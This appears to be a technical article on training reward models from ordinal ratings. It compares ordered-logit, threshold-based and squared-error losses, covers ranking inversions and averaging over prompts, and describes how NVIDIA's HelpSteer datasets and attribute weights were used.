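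The researchers' remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. They trained a Llama model on graded comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset with three values of λ:

- With λ = 0, the thresholds kept growing throughout training, and the outermost grew fastest. The rewards of preferred and rejected responses also moved steadily apart.
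- With λ = 0.1, the thresholds eventually settled, but they got there in jumps, with stable phases between periods of rapid change.
- With λ = 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 steps.

The curve for λ = 0 is consistent with the theorem but does not test it directly, because the theorem requires a perfect fit and a run on the same data predicted the exact level for about 85% of the training comparisons. Such growth can evidently begin well before a network fits all the training comparisons.

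The researchers suggest that the jumps at λ = 0.1 occur because the model learns coarse distinctions first and then finer ones. Memorisation is another possible explanation. They trained the model for eight passes through the data, and a network that has seen an example before may suddenly fit it much better. If memorisation is the cause, the jumps should coincide with the start of a new pass. The rewards were unreliable during the jumps, so the researchers excluded checkpoints from those periods when selecting models.

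Across the models and datasets tested, values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. These values may not transfer directly to other code because, for a given λ, the strength of the penalty depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average over ratings.

The penalty does not ensure a finite optimum for a fully flexible network, although the researchers also write that it does. Even with fixed thresholds, training on a top-rated response always pushes its score up, so that score has no finite best value. Once the score is 5 above the highest threshold, the slope of the loss is only 0.007 in size, and early stopping or a penalty on the network's weights can limit the remaining drift.

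### Immediate-threshold and all-threshold losses

A developer can also train thresholds without a probability model for the grades. Rennie and Srebro, in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, compare two ways to penalise a score that is on the wrong side of a threshold or too close to it. Both work with several penalty functions, including the hinge function from support vector machines. The versions below use the logistic penalty.

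The immediate-threshold loss uses only the thresholds on either side of the observed grade k:

−log σ(s − ζ_(k−1)) − log σ(ζ_k − s)

The lowest and highest grades have only one of these terms. The all-threshold loss includes a term for every threshold, which is −log σ(s − ζ_j) if the threshold is below the observed grade and −log σ(ζ_j − s) if it is above. A score that is several grades too high is on the wrong side of several thresholds and incurs a penalty for each.

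For a score of 1 and the thresholds in the worked example, the losses are as follows.

| Observed grade | Ordered logit | Immediate-threshold | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 6.94 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.16 | 3.44 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.94 |

For a middle grade, the ordered-logit loss equals the immediate-threshold loss plus −log(1 − e^(−w)), where w is the width of the grade's interval. Every middle interval here has a width of 1.5, so the difference is always 0.25. The extra term does not depend on the score, so with fixed thresholds the two losses train the network identically. When the thresholds are learned, the losses place them differently. The extra term becomes infinite as an interval closes, so ordered logit keeps an interval open for every grade that occurs, while the immediate-threshold loss can close the interval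 of a rare grade.

The all-threshold loss sums the losses of the four logistic regressions that make up an ordered logit for grades 0 to 4. The thresholds that minimize it are in order even without the exponential formula. For example, more ratings are at or below grade 2 than at or below grade 1, so more ratings push ζ_2 up than ζ_1. But the loss treats one rating as four separate observations, so it is not the likelihood of the grade. Theorem 3.1 also applies to this loss.

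Rennie and Srebro tested the losses on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The all-threshold loss had the lowest mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and actual grades), and the difference was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). It also predicted the wrong grade least often, but that lead could easily be due to chance (p < 0.14).

Least squares did far worse, with a mean absolute error of 1.33. This is probably due more to how Rennie and Srebro fitted the baseline than to least squares itself, because predicting the middle grade every time on a five-point scale gives a lower error unless more than a third of the ratings are at the two extremes. They also recommend separate thresholds for each user, because people use rating scales differently.

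### Which error each loss minimises

A training loss is a substitute for the error the developer cares about. That error is often impossible to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. Pedregosa and colleagues study when this substitution is safe. They call a loss consistent with an error measure if, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, minimising the loss also gives the lowest possible expected error.

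Ordered logit, ordered probit and the all-threshold loss are consistent with absolute error. The immediate-threshold loss is consistent with 0–1 error, which counts every wrong grade equally. Fitting the grades by least squares and rounding the output to the nearest grade is consistent with squared error.

The first two results follow from what each loss compares at a threshold. With unlimited data, the logistic all-threshold loss sets ζ_k − s to the log-odds that the grade is at or below k, as ordered logit does. The score is therefore above ζ_k exactly when a grade above k is more likely than not, so it falls in the interval of the median grade, which minimises absolute error. The immediate-threshold loss instead compares neighbouring grades, as an adjacent-category model does. It sets ζ_k − s to log[P(z = k) / P(z = k + 1)], provided that these values increase with k. The score then passes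 ζ_k when grade k + 1 is more likely than grade k, so it falls in the interval of the most likely grade.

In ordered logit and probit, the interval that contains the score corresponds to the median grade because F(0) = 0.5. Complementary log-log noise gives F(0) = 0.63, so the score can fall in a different interval from the median grade. The developer can still find the median from the predicted probabilities.

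Pedregosa and colleagues extend the all-threshold loss to other error measures by giving more distant thresholds larger weights. For squared error the weights are 1, 3, 5 and so on, because these are the differences between successive squares. This loss outperformed least squares on 7 of 9 datasets, so consistency alone does not determine which loss works best with limited data.

The main results also assume that ζ_k − s can vary independently for each response and each threshold. In a reward model with shared thresholds, only s varies between responses, so the guarantees may not hold if the proportional-odds assumption fails, as with the safety warnings in medical answers.

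### Ordinal output layers for neural networks

Vargas and colleagues add a cumulative-link model to an image network. They reduce the network's last layer to a single output, the score, and pass the score through a layer that holds the thresholds. They minimise a loss based on quadratic weighted kappa instead of maximising the likelihood. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement and penalises errors by their squared distance. An ordinal reward model can have the same structure, with a language model in place of the image network.

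Another approach trains the network to make a series of yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the grade is above 0, above 1, above 2 and above 3. In the basic version each prediction has its own weights in the last layer, so the predictions can contradict each other. For example, the network might give a grade above 2 a probability of 60% but a grade above 1 only 55%.

CORAL (consistent rank logits) prevents this by using the same weights for every question and letting only the constant terms differ. The shared weights produce one score, the constants act as thresholds, and the training loss is the logistic all-threshold loss. CORAL therefore makes the same proportional-odds assumption as ordered logit.

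CORN (conditional ordinal regression for neural networks) keeps separate weights but estimates the probability that a grade is above k given that it is above k − 1, using only the ratings that satisfy the condition. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance of exceeding each grade, which can't increase as the grade rises. CORN is a sequential model without a shared score. It avoids the proportional-odds assumption, but it doesn't directly provide the single number that reinforcement learning needs, so a developer would have to compute one, such as the mean grade. The estimates for higher grades also use less data. With the 1,000 ratings above, the first estimate uses all of them and the last only 680.

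Thuy and colleagues compared an ordered-logit layer with regression, classification and three methods based on yes-or-no questions. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to predict the difficulty of exam questions in two datasets, and found that ordered logit did considerably better on complex tasks. Question difficulty is a different target from helpfulness, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models.

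### Turning probabilities into a prediction

An ordinal model outputs a score and a probability for each grade. The developer can summarise these as the most likely grade, the median grade, the mean grade or the latent score. The choice matters most when the thresholds are unevenly spaced. For example, with thresholds of −2, −0.2, 0.2 and 2 and a response score of 0.1, an ordered logit gives grades 0 to 4 probabilities of 0.11, 0.32, 0.10, 0.34 and 0.13.

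| Prediction | Value | What it is best for |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade (mode) | 3 | Predicting the exact grade as often as possible |
| Median grade | 2 | Minimising absolute error |
| Mean grade | 2.07 | Minimising squared error |
| Latent score | 0.1 | Ranking responses |

The score lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the interval for grade 2. Grade 2 is the median, but it is also the least likely of the five grades. Predicting grade 2 would be wrong 90% of the time, compared with 66% for grade 3, but its expected absolute error is lower, at 1.14 compared with 1.19. *Beyond Binary Preferences* treats choosing the interval that contains the score as equivalent to choosing the most likely grade. When the middle intervals are narrow, the two rules can give different predictions and therefore different accuracy figures.

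If the model's probabilities are accurate, a developer can compute any of these predictions from them, whichever loss produced the model. The mean grade has a particularly simple formula in ordered logit, since it is the sum of the chances of exceeding each threshold:

mean grade = σ(s − ζ_0) + σ(s − ζ_1) + σ(s − ζ_2) + σ(s − ζ_3)

The mean grade and the latent score always rank responses in the same order, but they give different incentives in reinforcement learning. With the thresholds from the earlier example, raising the latent score from −1 to 1 adds 1.2 to the mean grade, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.3. Using the mean grade as the reward therefore encourages a language model to improve mediocre responses before good ones. It also limits what the language model can gain by exploiting errors at the top of the scale, whereas the latent score has no upper limit. But the mean grade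 depends on the numerals assigned to the grades, so Stevens's objection to averaging ordinal grades applies.

Thuy and colleagues evaluate all the probabilities at once with the discrete ranked probability score. For each threshold, one takes the predicted probability of a grade at or below it, subtracts 1 if the observed grade is at or below it and 0 otherwise, and squares the result. The ranked probability score is the sum of these squares, and lower is better. With the earlier thresholds, it is 0.23 for a response with a score of 1 and a grade of 3. When a model predicts a single grade with certainty, the ranked probability score equals the absolute error, so one can use it to compare ordinal models with regression models whose outputs have been rounded.

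An ordinary average of this score mostly reflects performance on common grades. Thuy and colleagues therefore weight each observation by the inverse of its grade's frequency, so that every grade counts equally. In the dataset of 1,000 ratings, each 0 would count ten times as much as each 3. This reveals poor predictions for the rare 0s, but the weighted score is noisy when the test data contain few 0s.

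## What is lost when ratings are treated as numbers?

An ordinal likelihood takes extra work, since the thresholds need their own parameters, learning rate and regularisation. Squared error avoids this work and is the usual loss for regression reward models, such as those trained on HelpSteer ratings. It works almost as well as an ordinal likelihood if the developer only wants to rank responses and annotators disagree about equally on all of them. The gap can be larger when the developer averages rewards over many prompts, or when some responses divide annotators much more than others.

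### What squared error estimates

Suppose annotators' grades for a response have mean m and variance v. If the reward model outputs r, the expected squared error is

E[(r − z)²] = (r − m)² + v

The variance does not depend on r, so the best output is the mean grade m, whatever the distribution of the grades. For the response with a score of 1 in the worked example, m is 2.74.

Squared error also corresponds to a likelihood. If grades followed a normal distribution with mean r and variance v, the negative log-likelihood of a grade z would be

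(z − r)² / (2v) + ½ log(2πv)

If v is the same for every response, minimising this is the same as minimising the squared error. But grades on a 0-to-4 scale cannot have a constant variance, because they have little room to spread when their mean is near either end. For a mean grade of m, the variance is at most m(4 − m), which is 4 in the middle of the scale and only 0.39 at a mean of 3.9. The ordered logit from the worked example shows this effect.

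| Score s | Mean grade | Standard deviation of grades |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 2.74 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 0.30 |

A normal distribution with a mean of 3.63 and a standard deviation of 1 puts 19% of its probability above 4.5, where there are no grades.

Assuming the wrong variance wastes some data, though it does not bias the estimated mean. Squared error weights all grades equally, but grades at s = 3 are less noisy than grades at s = 1, so an efficient estimate of the mean would give each grade at s = 3 about 2.3 times the weight. Averaging the grades also discards a modest amount of information about s. If the thresholds are known, the average of 100 grades estimates s about as precisely as an ordered logit does with 96 grades when s = 1, or with 86 when s = 3.

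### Why the ranking is the same

If all annotators share the same thresholds and the noise has the same distribution for every response, a higher score raises the chance of exceeding each threshold, and so raises the mean grade. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, a squared-error model therefore ranks responses in the same order as the ordinal model.

This ranking doesn't depend on the numerals either. If the developer relabels the top grade from 4 to 7, the response with the higher score still has the higher mean.

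*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) notes that researchers have defended linear regression on ordinal data only on empirical grounds, for example by finding that its results are comparable to those of ordered probit or logit. The argument above gives a theoretical reason to expect these models to agree, at least on the order of predictions.

With limited data, the order of responses is least reliable at the top of the scale. The mean grade flattens out there, so an error of 0.1 in the predicted mean means an error of about 0.18 in the score at s = 1 but 1.7 at s = 5. Ordered logit has nearly the same problem, because a long run of 4s gives little information about how far a response is above the highest threshold. With 100 grades for a response at s = 5 and known thresholds, the standard error of the score is 0.47 under ordered logit and 0.52 when estimated from the average grade.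 Neither method separates excellent responses well, and a harder rating scale would help more than a different loss.

### Averaging over prompts

The two approaches can disagree when a developer averages rewards over prompts, as reinforcement learning does. Suppose one language model's responses always have a latent score of 1, while another's have a latent score of −1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half. Both have a mean latent score of 1, so a developer who uses the latent score as the reward is indifferent between them. Their mean grades are 2.74 and 2.59 respectively, so a developer who uses squared error prefers the consistent model.

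Neither average is obviously the right one. The noise sets the unit of the latent scale, so a large gap in scores means that annotators can reliably tell two responses apart, even if the difference matters little. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make this point about Bradley-Terry rewards in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone prefers a response with an obvious spelling error corrected, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are almost the same, so the model assigns both improvements about the same value.

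Ratings can do better here because an annotator can give the dangerous answer a 0 and the misspelled one a 3. But an ordinal model adjusts the distance between those grades according to how consistently annotators use them. If every annotator can spot a spelling error and the guideline requires a deduction for it, the model will estimate a wide gap even if the error is trivial.

Whitfill and Slocum also distrust the numerals on a Likert scale, and propose using money instead because differences between amounts have a meaning. They asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary choices. The test favoured the first model because only it had seen amounts in training, and the annotators never had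 to pay. Still, the result shows that binary choices left out information about strength of preference that annotators could give.

### How unequal are the steps?

Averaging grades is reasonable if people use the scale with nearly equal steps. The best recent evidence comes from research on wellbeing, where economists have long argued about whether to average answers to questions about life satisfaction. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in the UK and the US to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then to position the eleven options along a line, with gaps that matched how they had used the scale. The researchers measured each person's departure from equal steps by

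C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.174 after corrections for low effort and for near-equal answers that people had intended as equal. The researchers call this mildly non-linear, and placing the options at random gives about 0.3. But the departures from equal steps mostly varied from person to person, so they should partly cancel when a developer averages many people's ratings.

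Even a small departure from equal spacing can reverse a comparison of means. In the earlier example, relabelling the top grade from 4 to 7 reversed the order of the models graded 2, 2, 4 and 3, 3, 3. That change has a C of 0.43. If the five grades are instead worth 0, 1.05, 2.11, 2.74 and 4, C is 0.13 and the models tie. Any larger change in the same direction puts the first model ahead. Annotators grading helpfulness may not use a five-point scale as people use an eleven-point scale for life satisfaction, but they don't have to use it strangely for a reversal like this one to occur.

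Kaiser and Lepinteur also checked how often this problem affects published research. They reproduced 28,000 regression coefficients from 73 papers on wellbeing and looked for the smallest departure from equal steps that would reverse each coefficient's sign. About 25% could change sign under a plausible departure, and about 60% if any order-preserving relabelling was allowed. Results with strong statistical support were much less likely to change sign. The ratio of one effect to another was sensitive to the size of the steps, even when both signs were stable.

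Those ratios matter for a reward model because reinforcement learning often has to trade a loss on one prompt for a gain on another, and the outcome depends on the relative size of the two changes.

Using an ordinal model does not remove the problem. According to Kaiser and Lepinteur, the economists Bond and Lang showed in 2019 that order-preserving transformations can reverse virtually any finding from Likert data, and that very similar concerns apply to ordered probit and logit. These models estimate the spacing of the thresholds, but the analyst must first assume a distribution for the noise. A model with a stretched latent scale and a matching change in the noise distribution would fit the same ratings equally well.

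A developer can instead decide what each grade is worth. If grade k has value u_k, the reward is the expected value

u_0·P(z = 0) + u_1·P(z = 1) + … + u_4·P(z = 4)

The values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the mean grade. The table compares the consistent model with the uneven one under this and other choices.

| What the developer averages | Always s = 1 | Half s = −1, half s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
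| Grades worth 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| Grades worth 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3.55 | 3.76 |
| Grades worth −10, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.45 | 1.66 |

A developer of a medical assistant might choose something like the last row, because a single terrible answer can outweigh many good ones. Someone who wants a brainstorming tool and will discard the weak ideas anyway might choose the third row.

A model trained with squared error can estimate any of these expected values if the developer replaces the grades with the chosen values before training, but changing the values later means training again. With an ordinal model, the developer can apply the new values to the same predicted probabilities.

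### False alarms, misses and inversions

The argument for equal rankings relied on the assumption that the noise has the same spread for every response. The next table uses an ordered probit without that assumption. Each response has its own mean and standard deviation on the latent scale, and the thresholds are still −2.5, −1, 0.5 and 2.

| Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Mean grade | Compared with the response in the top row |
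|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3 | 2.97 | |
| 2.0 | 1 | 3.43 | False alarm: equal latent means, different mean grades |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.97 | Miss: different latent means, equal mean grades |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.34 | Inversion: lower latent mean, higher mean grade |

The scale's upper limit causes these mismatches. When impressions vary widely around 2.0, the very favourable ones still produce only a 4, while the very unfavourable ones produce a 1 or 0. A wide spread therefore lowers the mean grade of a good response and, by the same logic, raises that of a bad one.

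The terms come from *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018). Liddell and Kruschke call a model metric if it treats the grades as numbers with equal steps, as squared error and the t-test do. They searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert" and found that every article that analysed ordinal data had used a metric model. *Ordinal Models*, an online introduction to the subject, reports that there were 68 of these articles. Liddell and Kruschke demonstrate all three kinds of error and find that averaging several ordinal items does not solve the problem.

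The blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (Kruschke, 2018) compares real star ratings of two films. A t-test and an ordered probit strongly favour different films, and the ordered probit predicts the observed share of each star rating much better. A reader objected that one film had about ten times as many ratings as the other, so the statistical prior could have affected the film with fewer ratings more. He added that he would still buy the film that the ordered probit ranked lower. Kruschke agreed that there are many reasons not to judge a film by its latent mean alone, including how consistent the reviewers are.

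That concession matters for reward models too. Annotators give the response in the table's top row a 4 half the time, but 16% of them give it a 0 or a 1. They give the response in the bottom row a 4 only 34% of the time, but almost never less than a 3. The top response has the higher latent mean but the lower mean grade, and many developers would prefer the bottom one. The order of the mean grades is an error only if the developer wants to rank responses by latent mean.

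The usual ordinal reward model would not avoid the inversion either, because the basic cumulative-link model has one spread for all responses, whereas Liddell and Kruschke allow the spread to differ between groups. An ordered probit with the same thresholds and a spread of 1 would give the top response a score of about 1.2 and the bottom response about 1.8, ranking them in the same order as the mean grades. To recover the latent means, the reward model needs a second output for the spread τ. Learning τ from one or two grades per response is hard, because the network has to predict from the text alone how much annotators will disagree.

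### Is metric analysis usually safe?

Defenders of metric analysis point to simulations, some from the 1930s, in which t-tests and similar methods gave nearly correct error rates on data far from normal. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, a more recent simulation study, also finds these methods robust. It reports a modest loss of power (the chance of detecting a real difference) compared with continuous measurements, and suggests using samples about 25% larger to compensate. Much of that loss comes from recording only a few grades, and an ordinal model cannot recover that part.

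These results are compatible with Liddell and Kruschke's. If two groups' grades come from the same distribution, a t-test will rarely find a difference, even if the distribution is lopsided and bounded. Liddell and Kruschke's false alarms occur when the latent means are equal but the spreads differ. The mean grades then do differ, so the t-test's result is wrong only if it is read as a difference in latent means. More data would tend to lower the p-value without changing the conclusion.

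Factor analysis explains the correlations among many questionnaire items by a few underlying traits. Methodologists often recommend ordinal versions of it because the metric version, which treats ratings as numbers, gives biased estimates in simulations. In *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables*, Robitzsch (2020) objects that those simulations generate their data from an ordinal model, which guarantees that the ordinal model does better. He adds that one could just as easily generate ordinal data for which the metric model is correct and the ordinal one biased. He considers the two approaches equally defensible for items with three to six categories, but does not extend this to items with only two.

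He also considers spacing estimated only from the data no more realistic than equal steps, which he concedes are almost always implausible. His argument doesn't cover comparisons of group means, and a developer can still check which model predicts the observed grades better. A good fit would support the predicted grade probabilities, but it would not show that the latent scale is the right one to average.

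*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) takes a middle position, recommending that researchers check whether an analysis's statistical assumptions are plausible instead of following Stevens's rules about which statistics each kind of scale permits. For a reward model, the most useful check is whether the spread of grades differs between responses with similar means. This check requires several ratings per response.

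Researchers still differ in how they model ordinal data. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, reviewed 94 papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Among 28 uses of regression-type models on ordinal data, 10 were cumulative-link models and 13 were linear. Syiem and Velloso describe a long dispute over sums of several Likert items but broad agreement that researchers should not use metric models for a single item. A helpfulness grade is a single item, so using a metric model for it is less defensible than using one for a sum of items.

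Researchers have begun to apply the same warning to scores from language models acting as judges. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue that averaging such scores produces ranking inversions that more data cannot fix. In their simulations, an ordinal model recovers the true ranking from fewer judgements than simple averaging. But the model also corrects for several of the judges' biases, so the simulations don't show how much of the improvement comes from treating the scores as ordinal.

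### Statistical power in evaluations of generated text

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, isolate that loss more directly for experiments in which people rate texts from two systems to find out which is better. They fitted ordered probits to existing human evaluations, which covered tasks such as summarisation and restaurant descriptions, and used the fitted models to simulate new experiments. Each simulated experiment had 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. The real difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the whole distance. Howcroft and Rieser ran 100 simulations for each combination of settings and analysed the ratings with both an ordinal and a linear model, each of which allowed for differences between raters and between texts.

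The ordinal model detected the difference more often than the linear model in every setting, and its advantage was largest when the ratings were noisy and the difference small. With 50 texts, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. Most differences between real systems in the data were less than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. A researcher with 100 texts and 3 ratings each would need the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, unless the ratings had unusually little noise.

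Squared error probably wastes less of an annotation budget in reward modelling than the half that these results suggest. Robitzsch's objection applies, since the simulated ratings came from ordered probits. The twofold difference is also much larger than the information in the grades would suggest. In the worked example, the average grade uses 96% of the ratings at s = 1 and 86% at s = 3, so something else must account for most of the difference. Large differences between raters could be part of the cause, because they push more ratings towards the ends of the scale, where the linear model's assumption of constant variance is least accurate.

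The way the two models compute p-values may also contribute. Howcroft and Rieser corrected the linear model's p-values for the small number of raters, which is only about 12 in their smallest design (300 ratings at 25 per rater). The ordinal software's standard p-values use a normal approximation without this correction, so they can be too small, which would make the ordinal model look more powerful than it is. Simulations with two equally good systems would show whether this happens, but the smallest difference in the reported simulations was a quarter of the distance between thresholds.

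## How are reward models trained on multi-attribute ratings such as HelpSteer's?

Annotators often grade several attributes of each response, as they did for NVIDIA's HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 datasets. Developers then train one reward model to predict all the grades. NVIDIA trained its regression reward models on these datasets with squared error, but an ordinal model could use the same data and almost the same network.

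### The HelpSteer datasets

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, introduced the first dataset. It contains 37,120 responses that an in-house model wrote to about 10,500 prompts. Annotators gave each response five grades from 0 to 4:

- helpfulness, an overall judgement
- correctness, whether the response includes all the relevant facts without errors
- coherence, whether it is consistent and clear
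- complexity, how much expertise someone would need to write it
- verbosity, how much detail it includes

A single annotator graded each response independently of the other responses to the prompt. The annotation work therefore grows linearly with the number of responses, while the number of possible pairwise comparisons grows quadratically.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected fewer responses but more grades for each. The dataset has 21,362 responses, mostly from stronger models, with two for each of 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators graded each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most, and dropped a prompt if these still differed by more than 2 on the helpfulness of either response. In all, they and their annotation vendor excluded about half of the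 annotations.

| Attribute | Mean grade, HelpSteer | Mean grade, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement (κ), HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | | | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
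| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The last column is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the researchers clarified the guidelines and the vendor removed unreliable annotators, and to 0.79 after the final filtering. Dropping grades that disagree is bound to raise agreement, so 0.79 probably overstates how well two new annotators would agree. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how reward models select responses across prompts, gives a lower figure of 0.62 for the reliability of one annotator's helpfulness grade against the others'.

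Filtering matters more for an ordinal model than for a regression model. The noise in the grades sets the unit of the ordinal model's latent scale, so if filtering makes the grades look less noisy than annotators' grades really are, the model spreads its scores and thresholds too far apart and gives surprising grades too little probability. A regression model trained with squared error estimates only the mean grade, which filtering changes less unless the dropped grades are mostly on one side of the mean.

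### Overlapping attributes

The five ratings given to each response contain much less information than five independent ratings would. In HelpSteer, a linear regression on the other four attributes explains 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness, so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only 0.3 percentage points. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89%.

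Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became more important in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the responses were coherent, so they differed mainly in their factual errors. Another possible cause is a halo effect, in which an annotator who likes a response rates it highly on every attribute. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, which is higher than the agreement between two annotators on helpfulness, so some of the overlap may reflect one person's overall impression.

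### Crowded grades

With a mean of 3.64, coherence grades have little room to distinguish good responses from each other. Their κ is also low, but this does not mean that annotators often gave very different grades. If annotators use the grades equally often, then

κ = 1 − D / (2v)

where D is the average squared difference between two annotators' grades for the same response, and v is the variance of the grades. Coherence has a variance of only 0.42, compared with 1.61 for helpfulness, so even small disagreements lower its κ a great deal. If the published variances describe individual grades, D is 0.48 for coherence and 0.67 for helpfulness. If they describe averages of three grades, D is about 0.78 for both. Either way, annotators were no further apart on coherence.

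Ratings can also cluster at both ends of the scale. In *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, annotators initially rated questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding. A quarter of the way through the annotation, over 85% of the ratings were 1s or 5s. An ordinal model fitted to such data would be close to binary logistic regression, because so few ratings are 2s, 3s or 4s.

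### Grades that depend on the other response

HelpSteer2's grades may also be less absolute than they look. Its annotators graded the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because the researchers wanted a much better response to get a much higher grade. *Poolwise* reports a correlation of −0.08 between the two responses' helpfulness grades. One would expect a positive correlation, since a difficult prompt should lower both grades. Differences between prompts account for 24% of the variance in helpfulness in HelpSteer but only 2% in HelpSteer2.

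Annotators may have graded the second response partly against the first. The choice of responses could also explain some of the change, because all of HelpSteer's responses came from one model, while each HelpSteer2 pair came from two different sources. If comparison between responses is the main cause, a 4 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 4 on another. Replacing the squared-error loss with an ordinal likelihood would not fix this.

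### The regression model step by step

A regression reward model predicts the five grades in one pass through the network. The network first reads the prompt and response. It represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, but in these models each token's representation depends only on the text up to that point. Developers therefore use the representation of the final token, which can draw on the whole response. If h is this representation, a linear layer computes a predicted grade for each attribute a:

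r_a = w_a · h + b_a

The weights w_a and constant b_a belong to one attribute, while all five attributes share the network that produces h. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors:

(r_1 − z_1)² + (r_2 − z_2)² + … + (r_5 − z_5)²

The table shows this for an invented response.

| Attribute | Annotator's grade | Predicted grade | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3.4 | 0.36 |
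| Correctness | 4 | 3.6 | 0.16 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.8 | 0.04 |
| Complexity | 1 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

If every attribute has the same weight in the loss, attributes with more varied grades have more influence on the shared network. For example, a model that always predicts the HelpSteer2 mean for each attribute has a total loss of 0.85, and helpfulness and correctness account for 68% of it.

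Wang and colleagues trained two such models on HelpSteer2, one from Llama 3 70B and one from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. Training took two passes through the data in batches of 128, or only about 320 steps. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the Llama model was right 88.8% of the time and the Nemotron model 92.0%. Llama 3 70B reached only 66.1% when trained on HelpSteer with the same loss. HelpSteer2 has different prompts, better responses and more annotators per response, so the comparison does not show which change helped most. But the gap of nearly 23 points suggests that the data can matter more than the choice between squared error and an ordinal likelihood.

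### Choosing the weights

Reinforcement learning needs one reward, so the developer has to combine the five predictions. Wang and colleagues used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The invented response above scores 6.80 out of a possible 7.60. Complexity and verbosity have a weight of 0, so the reward does not directly encourage longer or more technical answers.

The researchers chose these weights because they best separated better responses from worse ones in RewardBench, the benchmark they also used to evaluate their reward models. If the reported accuracy uses these weights, it is slightly inflated, though three weights leave little room for overfitting.

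Because the attributes overlap, the exact split of weight between helpfulness and correctness hardly matters for typical responses. Moving 0.1 of weight from one to the other changes a response's total by about 0.04, while totals vary between responses by about 2. A developer can even train on helpfulness alone. Wang and colleagues did this with a regression model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and it scored 93.0 on RewardBench.

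The weights can matter more during reinforcement learning, because the language model may learn to produce responses that differ in helpfulness and correctness. For example, a reward model trained on few confident answers with invented citations may give such an answer a high helpfulness score.

NVIDIA used both datasets with SteerLM, an alternative to RLHF that replaces the weights with target grades. SteerLM trains a language model to write responses that match the grades in its input, so the developer can then ask for the desired combination. For HelpSteer2, the researchers asked for 4s in helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2s in complexity and verbosity. Target grades suit attributes such as verbosity, where the best grade is in the middle.

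The second version of SteerLM needs a probability for each grade, which a regression model doesn't provide. The researchers rescaled each predicted grade to a number r between 0 and 1 and treated it as the mean of a Beta distribution with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). The probability of a grade is then the difference between two cumulative probabilities, as in a cumulative-link model. But the boundaries between grades are fixed in advance, whereas a cumulative-link model estimates them from the grades. The spread of the Beta distribution comes from a separate calibration.

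### ArmoRM's learned weights

Fixed weights are awkward when an attribute's importance depends on the prompt. Safety is crucial for a question about mixing medicines and usually irrelevant for one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that sets the weights separately for each prompt.

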